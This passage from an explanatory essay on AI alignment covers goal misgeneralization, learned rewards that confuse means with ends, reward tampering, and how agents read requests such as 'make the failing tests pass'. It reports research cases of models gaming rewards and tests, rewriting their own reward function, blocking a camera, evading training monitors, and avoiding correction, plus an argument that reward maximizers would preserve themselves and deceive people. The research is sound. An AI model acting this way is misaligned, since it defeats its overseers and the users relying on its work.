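The obvious remedy is to include training cases that separate the intended goal from its substitutes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere at test. The mouse, however, kept relying on location until Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over quite a large region around the corner.

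In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured the share needed in three mazes of their own, using ordinary training on randomly generated levels.

| Environment | Substitute goal | Share of separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | End of the level | 2% was enough; they tried no smaller share above zero |
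| Cheese usually in a corner | The corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | The dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Keys | About 10% |

These shares are surprisingly high. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, "reward comes from the corner" is wrong 1% of the time. In a learner that weighs hypotheses by how well they predict reward, like the one that needed 410 labels to give up on strawberries, that hypothesis would fall behind "reward comes from cheese" by about 0.08 bits per level. Even a 100-bit head start would be gone after about 1,240 levels. Yet the real agents still went to the corner at 1%, and training longer helped only slightly in the maze with the dish, the only one where the researchers report trying it.

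The likely reason is that reward strengthens behaviour instead of scoring hypotheses, and an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If the share of separating levels is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

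Variation can also come too late. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously in a small world where it earned reward by chopping trees. The more trees were left, the faster they grew back. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Then it got good enough to fell nearly all the trees, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

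And trainers can only vary the conditions they think of. A scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might have learned to book restaurants when Alice wanted to see her friends. Few people would have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

### Is it all causal confusion?

Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on a correlation that doesn't hold everywhere. According to *ReCCoVER* (2022), researchers first noticed it in imitation learning, where a system copies an expert and picks up on things that merely accompany the expert's choices. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects causal confusion to CoinRun and notes that it can lead agents to pursue the wrong goal as well as to fail altogether. Goal misgeneralization may therefore seem to be just causal confusion in a competent agent.

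That fits the coin and the corner. It fits the keys badly, because keys do cause reward and the agent's error was to overrate them when they were plentiful. It doesn't fit the evaluator at all. The person's judgement directly causes the button press, so an agent that aims at it has made no causal mistake. Friedl and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. The agent that reports the engineer's opinion can be such an agent. With a perfect causal model, it would know which things cause the reward, but it would still have several causes to choose from.

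Causal confusion can also occur without goal misgeneralization, when a reward model is confused and an agent faithfully maximizes the faulty reward it gives. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies reward models trained to predict which of two pieces of behaviour was preferred. On several tasks the models predicted well, but agents trained on them scored very badly on the true reward, however much data the models had seen.

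The distinction affects which remedies work. *ReCCoVER* detects situations where relying on a correlation is harmful and suggests other features for the agent to use there. Such a method could direct an agent away from the end of the level and towards the coin, but an agent that aims at the evaluator's opinion has no such reliance to correct.

### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a way to find the separating cases without knowing the substitute goal in advance. An agent's regret on a level is the highest possible reward there minus the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. So their method, minimax regret, trains the agent against an adversary that chooses high-regret levels, with the aim of making the agent's worst regret as small as possible. They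 prove that if the agent comes within ε of this aim, its average reward will be within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels, however rare the separating ones were to begin with.

The results fell short of the theorem, but the method helped. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, every regret-based version produced an agent that found the cheese, while ordinary training did not. The strongest version edited levels to make new ones and computed regret exactly by solving each maze. It worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

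Few real tasks come with an exact solution, so the researchers also tried estimating regret from the agent's best score on each level. In the keys and chests maze, this made the level-editing version worse than ordinary training. Levels with few chests rarely produced a high score by luck, so their estimated regret was small and the adversary did not select them. When the original levels contained no separating cases, the method worked only if its edits could create some.

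The method also needs the reward to be correct in the unusual levels, which the researchers state as an assumption. In the strawberry room, the outcome depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose a button press earns the agent 10 points, fetching a real strawberry takes away 3, putting out a plastic one takes away 1, and the person can't tell them apart. An honest agent, which fetches the real strawberry, gets 7 points when it could have got 9 by using plastic. Its regret is 2 in every room with a plastic strawberry and 0 in the others. The adversary would pick the rooms with plastic and train the agent to use it. So the method protects a goal that the reward tracks, but if the reward tracks a later link in the causal chain, the method finds the cases that teach the agent to prefer that link.

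Shah and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the agent keeps every goal that fits the training data and asks a person when those goals would lead to different actions. That would have suited the mouse, which had only two serious candidates. With many candidates, an agent that waits until they all lead to the same action may rarely act.

### Language-model agents

All three kinds of target have counterparts in current language models, though the evidence is less clear than in the mazes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that were trained on harmful and harmless requests written in different styles and learned to use the style to decide when to behave safely. Like the end of the level, style is a correlate that isn't on the causal path, and it could easily differ between a formal safety audit and an ordinary user's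 messages.

Learners' biases differ between model families too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat on them. After training on some of the cheats, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models readily took up others they hadn't seen. Training significantly increased Qwen 3 models' use of unseen cheats only when they were explicitly asked to cheat.

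*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests models on text versions of well-known safety gridworlds, and its results show how easily different failures can be mistaken for one another. In one world, the reward was faulty. GPT-5-mini took a shortcut through a hazard whether or not a supervisor was present, and scored 28.1 on the reward it could observe but 13.4 on a hidden score that counted safety. Further reinforcement learning on smaller models widened the gap. In another world, the layout changed and GPT-5-mini averaged −34, where about 40 was possible. In one of those episodes it failed through incompetence, misjudging its position and walking into lava. In a world that tests whether agents resist being switched off, one Qwen model had an excellent safety score because it mistook the off switch for an item to collect. It behaved correctly while pursuing the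 wrong target, which a different environment could have exposed.

A wrong tendency can appear even with perfect labels and no change of environment. In the online post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal describes giving GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had one wrong test, with an instruction to pass the tests at any cost. The model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, removed the instruction and trained the model on what was left. It then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. A third of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned wanting to pass the tests, and training strengthened that reasoning along with the answers.

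The post distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization because the training problems had no ambiguity for the test problems to resolve. The result fits Turner's account of reward. It also depends on the starting model, since the same data reduced cheating in GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot. Nobody had yet trained a model on the answers alone, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

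Azarbal has also worked on a remedy, called recontextualization, that reverses the same procedure. Trainers have the model generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train it as if it had given those answers under a prompt that tolerates misbehaviour.

Another option is to reward each step of a model's reasoning as well as the result. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most of the evidence for this comes from mathematics, where a grader can check steps one at a time. The key-collecting agent moved competently towards a key at every step, so a grader that looked only at single steps might have approved them all.

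## Specifying reward: causes that come too early and too late

The agent that hoarded keys learned to overvalue a means even though its reward was correct. People can also build this mistake into the reward itself. They may reward an event too early in the causal chain, such as carrying a strawberry towards the pedestal, because it usually leads to what they want. Or they may reward an event too late in the chain, such as the button press, because a machine can count presses. An agent that learns either reward perfectly will pursue the wrong thing.

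### Why people's choices reveal value instead of reward

Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices instead of writing one by hand. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a program searches for the reward function that best explains many such picks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a reward function learned this way can reward means as if they were ends. In one example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same either way, but a helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

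The standard method confuses reward with value. The reward r of a state is how good the state is in itself. Its value V is the total reward expected from that state onwards, measured against the long-run average. Carrying a strawberry is a small nuisance, so its reward is slightly negative, but its value is high because a strawberry on the pedestal comes next. Someone who compares two clips will naturally consider where each is heading. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that she adds the value of each clip's final state to the rewards along the way, whereas the standard method assumes that she adds up only the rewards.

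In the simplest case, each clip shows a single step from state s, and one ends in state a and the other in state b.

1. The person compares r(s) + V(a) with r(s) + V(b). The r(s) cancels, so she picks the first clip with probability σ(V(a) − V(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in scores into a probability.
2. The standard method tries to explain her picks with a learned reward r̂. It expects her to compare r̂(s) + r̂(a) with r̂(s) + r̂(b), and so to pick the first clip with probability σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)).
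3. With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two probabilities equal, so r̂(a) − r̂(b) = V(a) − V(b).

If such comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Longer clips yield a mixture of reward and value. These results depend on the assumption about how people choose, which is plausible but not established. Marklund and colleagues cite as evidence for it a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which reward functions learned from people's choices reflected anticipated reward.

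### How a slight mistake becomes a severe one

Rewarding states for their value can do harm, even though valuable states lie on the way to the goal. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example. The table sets their example in the strawberry room, with a terminal reward of 20.

| State | In the strawberry room | Reward per step | What happens if the agent moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
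| Common state | Waiting for a delivery | 0 | It has a strawberry with probability 0.01, and otherwise keeps waiting |
| Instrumental goal | Carrying a strawberry | −1 | The strawberry is on the pedestal |
| Terminal goal | Strawberry on the pedestal | 20 | Someone eats it and the agent is waiting again |

In the first two states the agent can also choose to stay where it is. Only the first step is slow.

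The intended policy always moves on to the next stage. On average, it waits for 100 steps, carries a strawberry for one step and has it on the pedestal for one step. This earns a reward of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. The worst possible policy fetches a strawberry and then carries it forever, which earns −1 per step.

If we set the value of waiting at 0, carrying has a value of about 18.63 and the pedestal about 19.81. A reward function learned from one-step comparisons would assign those amounts as rewards. The agent would then never put its strawberry down, because carrying it forever would yield 18.63 per step, while the intended policy would average (18.63 + 19.81)/102, or about 0.38 per step.

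A much smaller error has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues describe a partly mistaken reward as

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is the degree of conflation. The longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), includes the exact condition under which the agent stays put. With the numbers above, it does so once β exceeds about 0.06. If we change only the reward for carrying, anything above about 0.2 per step is enough, which is 1% of the reward for the pedestal. For any fixed β, however small, they prove that the agent does as badly as possible if the terminal reward is large enough and the first step slow enough.

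Two properties of the environment make the error severe:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states offer a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The problem disappears if we remove the first property from the strawberry example. If a delivery came at every step, the intended policy would put a strawberry on the pedestal every third step. Even an agent rewarded purely for value would then follow that policy, because it would earn 6.67 per step by moving on but only 6.33 by carrying forever.

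The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward functions. They find the same pattern in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, and getting the key would have ended the level. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of good therapy. Early in treatment, a therapist asks a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute. An AI rewarded for such moments could keep asking for one-minute efforts, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

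Language models can fall into similar loops. In a text version of a boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, though the designers want it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one tile, even after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned the same loop through reinforcement learning, earning about 22 points but scoring about 0 on a hidden measure of progress round the track. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore, since the trained models never tried a full lap. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that did complete laps, earned only 24 points while scoring 48 on the hidden measure. Even if the other models had explored, they seem to have had little reward to gain by changing.

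### When rewarding a means does no harm

Trainers often reward means on purpose, because an agent that gets frequent feedback learns faster. One safe way is to reward progress by adding the change in value at each step to the true reward. The agent then gains 18.63 when it picks up a strawberry and another 1.19 when it puts it on the pedestal, and it loses 19.81 when it goes back to waiting. Apart from rounding, these added rewards cancel over every round trip, and the agent gets nothing extra for carrying a strawberry forever. Ng, Harada and Russell described a general way to build such rewards in 1999. The safety depends on getting the added rewards right, though. Marklund and colleagues mention a related scheme that rewards each action by comparing it with the best available one. It preserves the best policy if the comparison is exact, but agents did poorly in experiments where the learned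 comparison was only approximate.

Another option is to learn reward and value as separate functions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) fits both to people's choices at once. One-step comparisons from a shared starting point can't separate them, since the reward cancels. But suppose a person chooses between two clips, one that ends with the agent carrying a strawberry and one in which it carries the strawberry for an extra step. The value of carrying the strawberry cancels, so her answer depends on the reward for the extra step.

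This approach can also handle mistaken beliefs. In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, so she approves when it heads left. A method that assumed her beliefs were correct would infer that she liked the left edge for its own sake. Fitting reward and value separately can give the left edge a high value but no special reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the recovered reward function ranks whole futures as the person would, if some reward function can express her preferences and she imagines every clip continuing according to the same policy and the same laws. The later paper acknowledges that perfect separation may not be achievable in practice, and in the strawberry example a 6% error was enough to ruin the result.

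Using value as the reward caused trouble because the agent added it up over time. An agent that cares only about its next state can use the same reward without going wrong. When it is already carrying a strawberry, its next state is worth 18.63 if it keeps carrying and 19.81 if it puts the strawberry on the pedestal, so it chooses the pedestal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents this way. An overseer rewards each action according to how useful she expects it to be later, and training optimizes each step for its own reward, so later rewards never strengthen earlier actions.

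In one MONA experiment, an agent on a grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then scored with both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the trainers scored with the model's own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. With the same feedback, MONA produced a lower measured score but better code.

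The overseer has to base her approval on how good a plan looks, without waiting to see what it leads to, which makes it hard for an agent to learn strategies better than anything she can foresee. When Farquhar and colleagues instead computed approval by letting a frozen model finish the task, exploits returned. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. If the overseer approves of a plastic strawberry as soon as she sees it on the pedestal, putting it there is still the agent's best move.

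### Tampering with the signal

Blocking the camera is an error of the second kind, in which the reward depends on a late link that the agent can manipulate. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies such errors with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it maximizes and circles for everything else. An agent can use a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the reward. A diagram can therefore rule out a motive for tampering, but it can't establish one, because a variable on the path may make no difference.

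| Path from action to reward | Example |
|---|---|
| Action → state of the world → reward | The agent fetches a strawberry |
| Action → reward function → reward (reward function tampering) | The agent rewrites the program that computes its reward |
| Action → relation between world and observation → observation → reward (input tampering) | A self-driving car exploits a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived |

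In the strawberry room, persuading the person to count raspberries as strawberries would be tampering with the reward function. Using a replica would be tampering with the input, because it breaks the connection between strawberries and what she sees. This classification depends on the designers' assumptions. They may want the reward function to change when the person corrects it, and the physical facts alone don't distinguish a correction from tampering.

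*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents tampering as the only rational course for an agent whose goal is to maximize reward. Even the prospect of tampering later would give such an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people. Like Cohen's argument, this one assumes that the agent cares about the reward itself, a premise Turner disputes.

There is some experimental evidence of tampering by language models. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1% of cases and that further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. It also cautions that such a series of tasks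 may not arise naturally.

Çağatan and Zhao tested input tampering with a game about watering tomatoes, in which a bucket makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 for how watered the tomatoes looked and 3.4 for actual watering, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. These numbers are hard to interpret because the prompts didn't tell the models what the task was, so a model that used the bucket may not have known that anyone wanted the tomatoes watered.

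### Tying the objective to a chosen variable

Designers could lock or encrypt the reward process, but a capable enough agent may find a way in. Everitt and colleagues prefer to change what the agent maximizes. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that time. A standard agent making a decision at time k maximizes the sum over future times of

R(S_t; Θ_t).

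In current-reward-function optimization, the agent maximizes the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k),

so it judges every future state by the function in force now. Rewriting the function no longer makes the future look better.

In one example game, the reward function initially rewards rocks, but the user wants diamonds. The user corrects the reward function if the agent visits the user, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain squares.

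| Type of agent | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Standard | Alters the function so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both |
| Uses the current function and allows for later changes to its aims | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and plans as if its aims will never change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row protects a faulty goal because it foresees that its corrected self would stop collecting rocks. The agent in the third row has no reason to resist or seek correction. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a similar game in which a standard agent earned more reward than one that used its current reward function, but did worse at collecting diamonds.

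The design assumes that the agent can apply the reward function to situations that haven't happened and predict those situations well enough to compare plans. The function must also score only states of the world, and must not itself affect the world. It would affect the world if, for example, people cooperated only with agents that had certain aims, and an agent would then have a reason to change its own.

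In the strawberry room, an agent of this kind wouldn't drug the person to make her approve of stones, because it would judge the result by her present standards. It might still use a plastic strawberry, which those standards accept.

For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues turn to a proposal that Hibbard made in 2012, which is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that tapes a picture of a strawberry over its webcam knows what it has done. It believes that the pedestal is empty, so it earns nothing. This demands more of the agent's model of the world:

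- The model has to represent whether a strawberry is there. If it is trained to predict observations, it has a reason to do so only if some possible observation would reveal the strawberry.
- The reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. One version of the model might encode 90% confidence in a strawberry as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9), in which case an unchanged reward function would favour the opposite outcome.
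- The agent must have no reason to distort its model. It has none if it plans as if the model will stay the same. If it allows for later changes, it may try to prevent them, including improvements.

A different approach treats the person's labels as evidence about the reward function she intends, much as de Font-Reaulx treats reward as evidence about basic value. Such an agent gains nothing by faking labels. But it never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the labels relate to that reward. The designers have to specify the relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss genuine corrections. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that estimates the reward function people would have taught it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. This removes the agent's influence on the labels but not the person's own mistakes.

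These designs protect an objective once somebody has specified it, but Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good one. A learned model of the world doesn't come with a variable labelled "strawberry". *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes one way to look for such a variable, by searching for why certain outputs of the model are correlated. The example uses simple patterns that move across a grid, but ARC intends the method to work equally well for finding a strawberry in a model of quantum physics.

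### Staying close to the training examples

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that an agent should learn concepts that are narrow as well as simple. Suppose someone tells us that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also covers infinitely many numbers we know nothing about. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" covers only seven. A list of just the four positive examples is narrower still, but it isn't a simple rule.

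A narrow concept is attractive because trainers don't have to foresee every way of going wrong. An agent that has seen five good burritos and five other objects has no reason to add "and not poisonous" to its concept unless one of the other objects was a poisoned burrito. Even then, it might learn to avoid one poison and not another. A narrow concept excludes even poisons that nobody thought of, because none of the good burritos contained any. Arbital stresses that the boundary has to enclose burritos and not images of burritos, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a good one.

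Conservatism, which Arbital mostly presents as a remedy for concepts that are too broad, also affects which link the agent pursues. Every successful training case contains all five links, from the purchase to the button press, and a narrow concept can require them all. That excludes the hoarded berries, the replica and the robot without anyone having to choose the target link. Similarly, a commenter on Arbital suggests making whatever is most likely to be a burrito, given our uncertainty about what "burrito" means. An ordinary strawberry that the person sees and approves of satisfies all five candidate goals, so it is the safest choice for an agent that doesn't know which goal is right.

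The drawback is that the agent cares about too much. If every training strawberry came from one supermarket, it will want the same brand from the same shop. If its concept includes the button press, it also has a reason to keep the person in the room. To avoid drastic methods, Arbital proposes conservative planning, in which the agent prefers steps like those in plans people have already approved, or flags unusual steps for someone to check. This is useful as long as the checker can judge the steps. Arbital also warns that a powerful agent may search within the concept's boundary for an extreme case, and that even a narrow concept may contain a dangerous one.

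### Barring the path through the labeller

Arbital also considers restricting how a concept may explain the labels. The learner would look for a simple relation between what is on the pedestal and whether a positive label arrives, but the designers would prevent that relation from passing through the learner's model of the person or of anything that pushes the button. To do this, the designers would need to be able to find those models inside the learner.

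The training data favor the barred concept, because a concept that accounts for the person's regular mistakes predicts the labels better. If the learner can't use its model of her, it can predict the labels equally well with an elaborate description of the object that covers exactly the things that would fool her. The learner has then adopted the barred concept in another form, but its causal model shows no path through the person. This may not happen until after testing, once the learner has become more capable.

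Arbital suggests several safeguards. Designers could cap the concept's complexity once it works well, which would help only while a concept that covertly modelled the person was more complex than one that described just the object. They could look for signs that a description of the object had begun to function as a description of the person. Or they could use strong rules that make the learner keep everything it infers about the person in its model of her. Arbital reports no tests of these ideas, but its proposed toy experiment could also let the agent discover, only after training, new regularities in the labeller's behaviour or new ways to press the button.

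A recent training method keeps a different link, the monitor's verdict, out of the reward. Developers often use a monitor to catch cheating during training and subtract a penalty when it flags something. The model can learn to evade the monitor, as with the second supervisor's override button. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) introduces GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which of the model's parameters to update. This is meant to confine unwanted behaviour to parameters that developers can remove. Cheating that the monitor misses still receives full reward, so the method reduces the incentive to deceive the monitor but does not correct the reward.

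Requiring the learner to put its inferences about the person into a model of her looks more promising than a ban, because the learner can then use her mistakes to predict the labels without building them into its concept of a strawberry. Marklund and Van Roy's remedy has the same form, though neither source makes the comparison. They give the learner a separate value function to capture what the person expects to happen, which keeps those expectations out of the reward function.

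However, the labels may not determine how to divide the work. Suppose the person always accepts good replicas. "The target is a strawberry, and replicas fool her" and "the target is a strawberry or a good replica, and nothing fools her" then predict the same labels. Marklund and Van Roy can separate reward from value by asking for different comparisons, but collecting more of her judgements won't separate these two hypotheses. The trainers would need independent evidence of which objects were real, for example from cutting some of them open after she had judged them. They would also have to tell the learner that this evidence overrides her judgement, and an agent that could fake the inside of a strawberry would defeat that check too.

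## Reading instructions that leave the target open

Instead of rewarding examples, people can tell the agent what they want. This doesn't always identify the target either, because people often ask for one link in a causal chain when they care about another.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man at a pump who is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. These are all true descriptions of one action, and asking "Why?" puts them in order. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to refill the supply, and refills the supply to poison the inhabitants.

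Some true descriptions don't belong in such a series. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, imagines someone who is typing, preparing a class handout, and about to crash the computer without realizing it. If we ask why he is crashing it, he will answer that he didn't know he was. Anscombe also considers a man who knows the water he is pumping is poisonous but says he was only doing his job. If he is sincere, the poisoning resembles the side effects in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. But Anscombe asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so.

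We can also check what an action is for. According to Anscombe, a man who pumps to refill the supply can't also accept that pumping won't refill it.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) points out that someone who plans an action goes through the series in reverse, from the end to the means. A person who makes a request has often done some of this planning already and mentions only the step it led to. Suppose the owner of the house wants a full tank and tells a helper to pump some water, but the pipe to the tank has burst. A helper who knows what the water is for will stop and report the leak. One who takes the words as the whole goal will keep pumping. (Anscombe's subject is what people do, so applying the series to requests is an extension.)

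### "Make the failing tests pass"

Programmers check code with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose a function should take 10% off every order, but its three tests fail. The user tells a coding agent, "Make the failing tests pass." The causal chain has three links:

1. The code works correctly.
2. The tests pass.
3. The user sees that they pass and is satisfied.

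The request names the second link, passing tests, but this user probably wants the first, correct code. Passing tests are evidence that the code is correct but don't make it correct. The man at the pump, by contrast, wanted something that came after the pumping. This user could also want something later, for example if her company blocks every release until the tests pass. An agent that asks "Why?" about a request may therefore have to look in both directions along the chain.

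| What the user is after | What the agent would do | Facts about her that favour this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Code that works | Repair the function; if a test is wrong, report it and leave it failing | Customers will use the function |
| Passes on these exact tests | Make any change that passes them, such as storing the three expected answers | She is trying out the testing system and will throw the code away |
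| Tests that fit the code she has | Update the tests | She has just changed the discount on purpose, and the tests still expect the old one |
| Her own satisfaction | Do whatever pleases her, even if that means hiding the fault | She wouldn't mind being deceived, which is true of almost nobody |

The readings can also differ in how specific they are. If the tests use orders of £20, £50 and £80, code that returns £18, £45 and £72 for those amounts and nonsense for all others will pass. The code is correct for the tested inputs but not for orders in general.

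When the fault is in the code, a repair fixes the code, makes the tests pass and satisfies the user, so the agent doesn't need to work out which of these she wants. These goals lead to different actions when a shortcut is easier than a repair or when the tests themselves are wrong.

Shortcuts are often available because tests miss many faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked six coding agents to write full test suites for 165 open-source applications from written specifications, then planted faults in the applications. The best agent's tests caught only 55% of the faults, and the tests from four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. The agents seemed to understand the specifications, since 88% of their tests were valid on average. An agent whose goal was to pass tests like these could often succeed with faulty code.

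### Proportionality as a rule for speakers

A speaker's choice of words also gives some evidence of what she means. On one view of proportionality, we prefer "red" to "scarlet" only because of what the choice of word conveys. In an example from Maslen (2009), in *Proportionality and the Metaphysics of Causation*, "being hit by a red bus" seems too detailed as the cause of an injury, "being hit" not detailed enough, and "being hit by a bus" about right. On Bontly's account, which relies on Grice's rule for conversation, mentioning the colour suggests that it mattered.

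Maslen explains the same intuition by an implied contrast. "The red bus caused the injury" suggests a comparison with a bus of another colour, which would have done the same harm. The speaker should have made clear that the comparison was with no bus at all. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* notes that this explains only why too much detail is a fault, so anyone who finds "being hit" too vague needs another explanation.

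Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build a mathematical model that covers both faults. It has four steps:

1. A listener assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work and has a decision to make.
2. If he took the speaker literally, "because X" would lead him to rule out every possibility in which X was not a cause, and nothing else.
3. The speaker knows the truth. She chooses the words that would lead this literal listener to the best decision, after subtracting the cost of saying and understanding them.
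4. The real listener works out which possibilities would have made her choose those words:

Pr(possibility | words) ∝ Pr(possibility) × Pr(words | possibility).

The explanation is good to the extent that it improves his decision.

In their version of the pigeon example, Alice and Bob see a pigeon peck at a scarlet target. Bob wants to buy targets for a demonstration and doesn't know whether the pigeon would also peck at crimson or blue. He succeeds only if he buys exactly the colours that work. If he thinks the four possibilities equally likely, he has a 25% chance of guessing right. The table shows how each true answer would change that chance if he took it literally.

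| Colours that work | Bob's chance of buying the right targets after each true answer | Alice's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | "scarlet" 25% | "scarlet" |
| Scarlet and crimson | "scarlet" 25%, "red" 50% | "red" |
| Scarlet and blue | "scarlet" 25%, "scarlet or blue" 50% | "scarlet or blue" |
| All three | "scarlet" 25%, "red" 50%, "scarlet or blue" 50%, "coloured" 100% | "coloured" |

Bob can work backwards from the last column. When Alice says "red", he infers that scarlet and crimson work and that blue doesn't, because if blue worked, she would have said "coloured". He then buys the right targets, so her answer raises his chance of success from 25% to 100%. If she had said "scarlet", her answer would have been true but worse than no answer, because he would have inferred that only scarlet worked and bought too few colours. The preference for "red" follows from Alice's wish to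 be useful and Bob's knowledge of that wish, without any requirement in the model that causes be proportional.

What Bob can infer depends on how much effort Alice's wording takes. "Scarlet or blue" is awkward, and if it takes too much effort, Alice will say "scarlet" in the third row as well as the first. Bob then can't tell whether blue works.

The model also applies to the choice between links in a causal chain. Harding and colleagues discuss an example from Norwood Russell Hanson in which four people explain the same road death. A physician cites bleeding, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. All four causes belong to one causal model, but each is useful to a different audience. For example, a jury needs to know about the driver, and engineers need to know about the brake.

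Harding and colleagues also criticize Bas van Fraassen's rule that an explanation is better if it screens off its rivals. The rule would always select later causes, but some experiments have found that people prefer earlier ones. When the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide, Harding and colleagues' model scores a cause by how often changing it would change the effect, which in simple cases is the same as the contrast measure. In the strawberry room, the person's judgement would score higher than the strawberry, so the account also needs information about purposes to avoid selecting the later link.

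### From explanations to requests

Anscombe compares a shopper's list with one that a detective makes while following him. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. An explanation is like the detective's list, because it has to fit the facts, and a request is like the shopper's.

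Harding and colleagues model only explanations, but we can adapt their model to requests. The listener is then uncertain about what the speaker wants instead of how the world works, and the outcome matters to the speaker. The reasoning about grain carries over well. If a person asks for a strawberry on the pedestal, the agent can infer that a banana won't do, because otherwise she could have asked for a fruit. It can also infer that it doesn't matter which farm the strawberry comes from, because otherwise she could have named the farm.

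The same reasoning doesn't work as well for position. If a user asks for passing tests, an agent shouldn't infer that she doesn't care about working code just because she could have asked for it. She may expect the tests to pass only if the code works, in which case both requests would seem to her to have the same result. She would then choose the one that is easier to say or whose result is easier to check.

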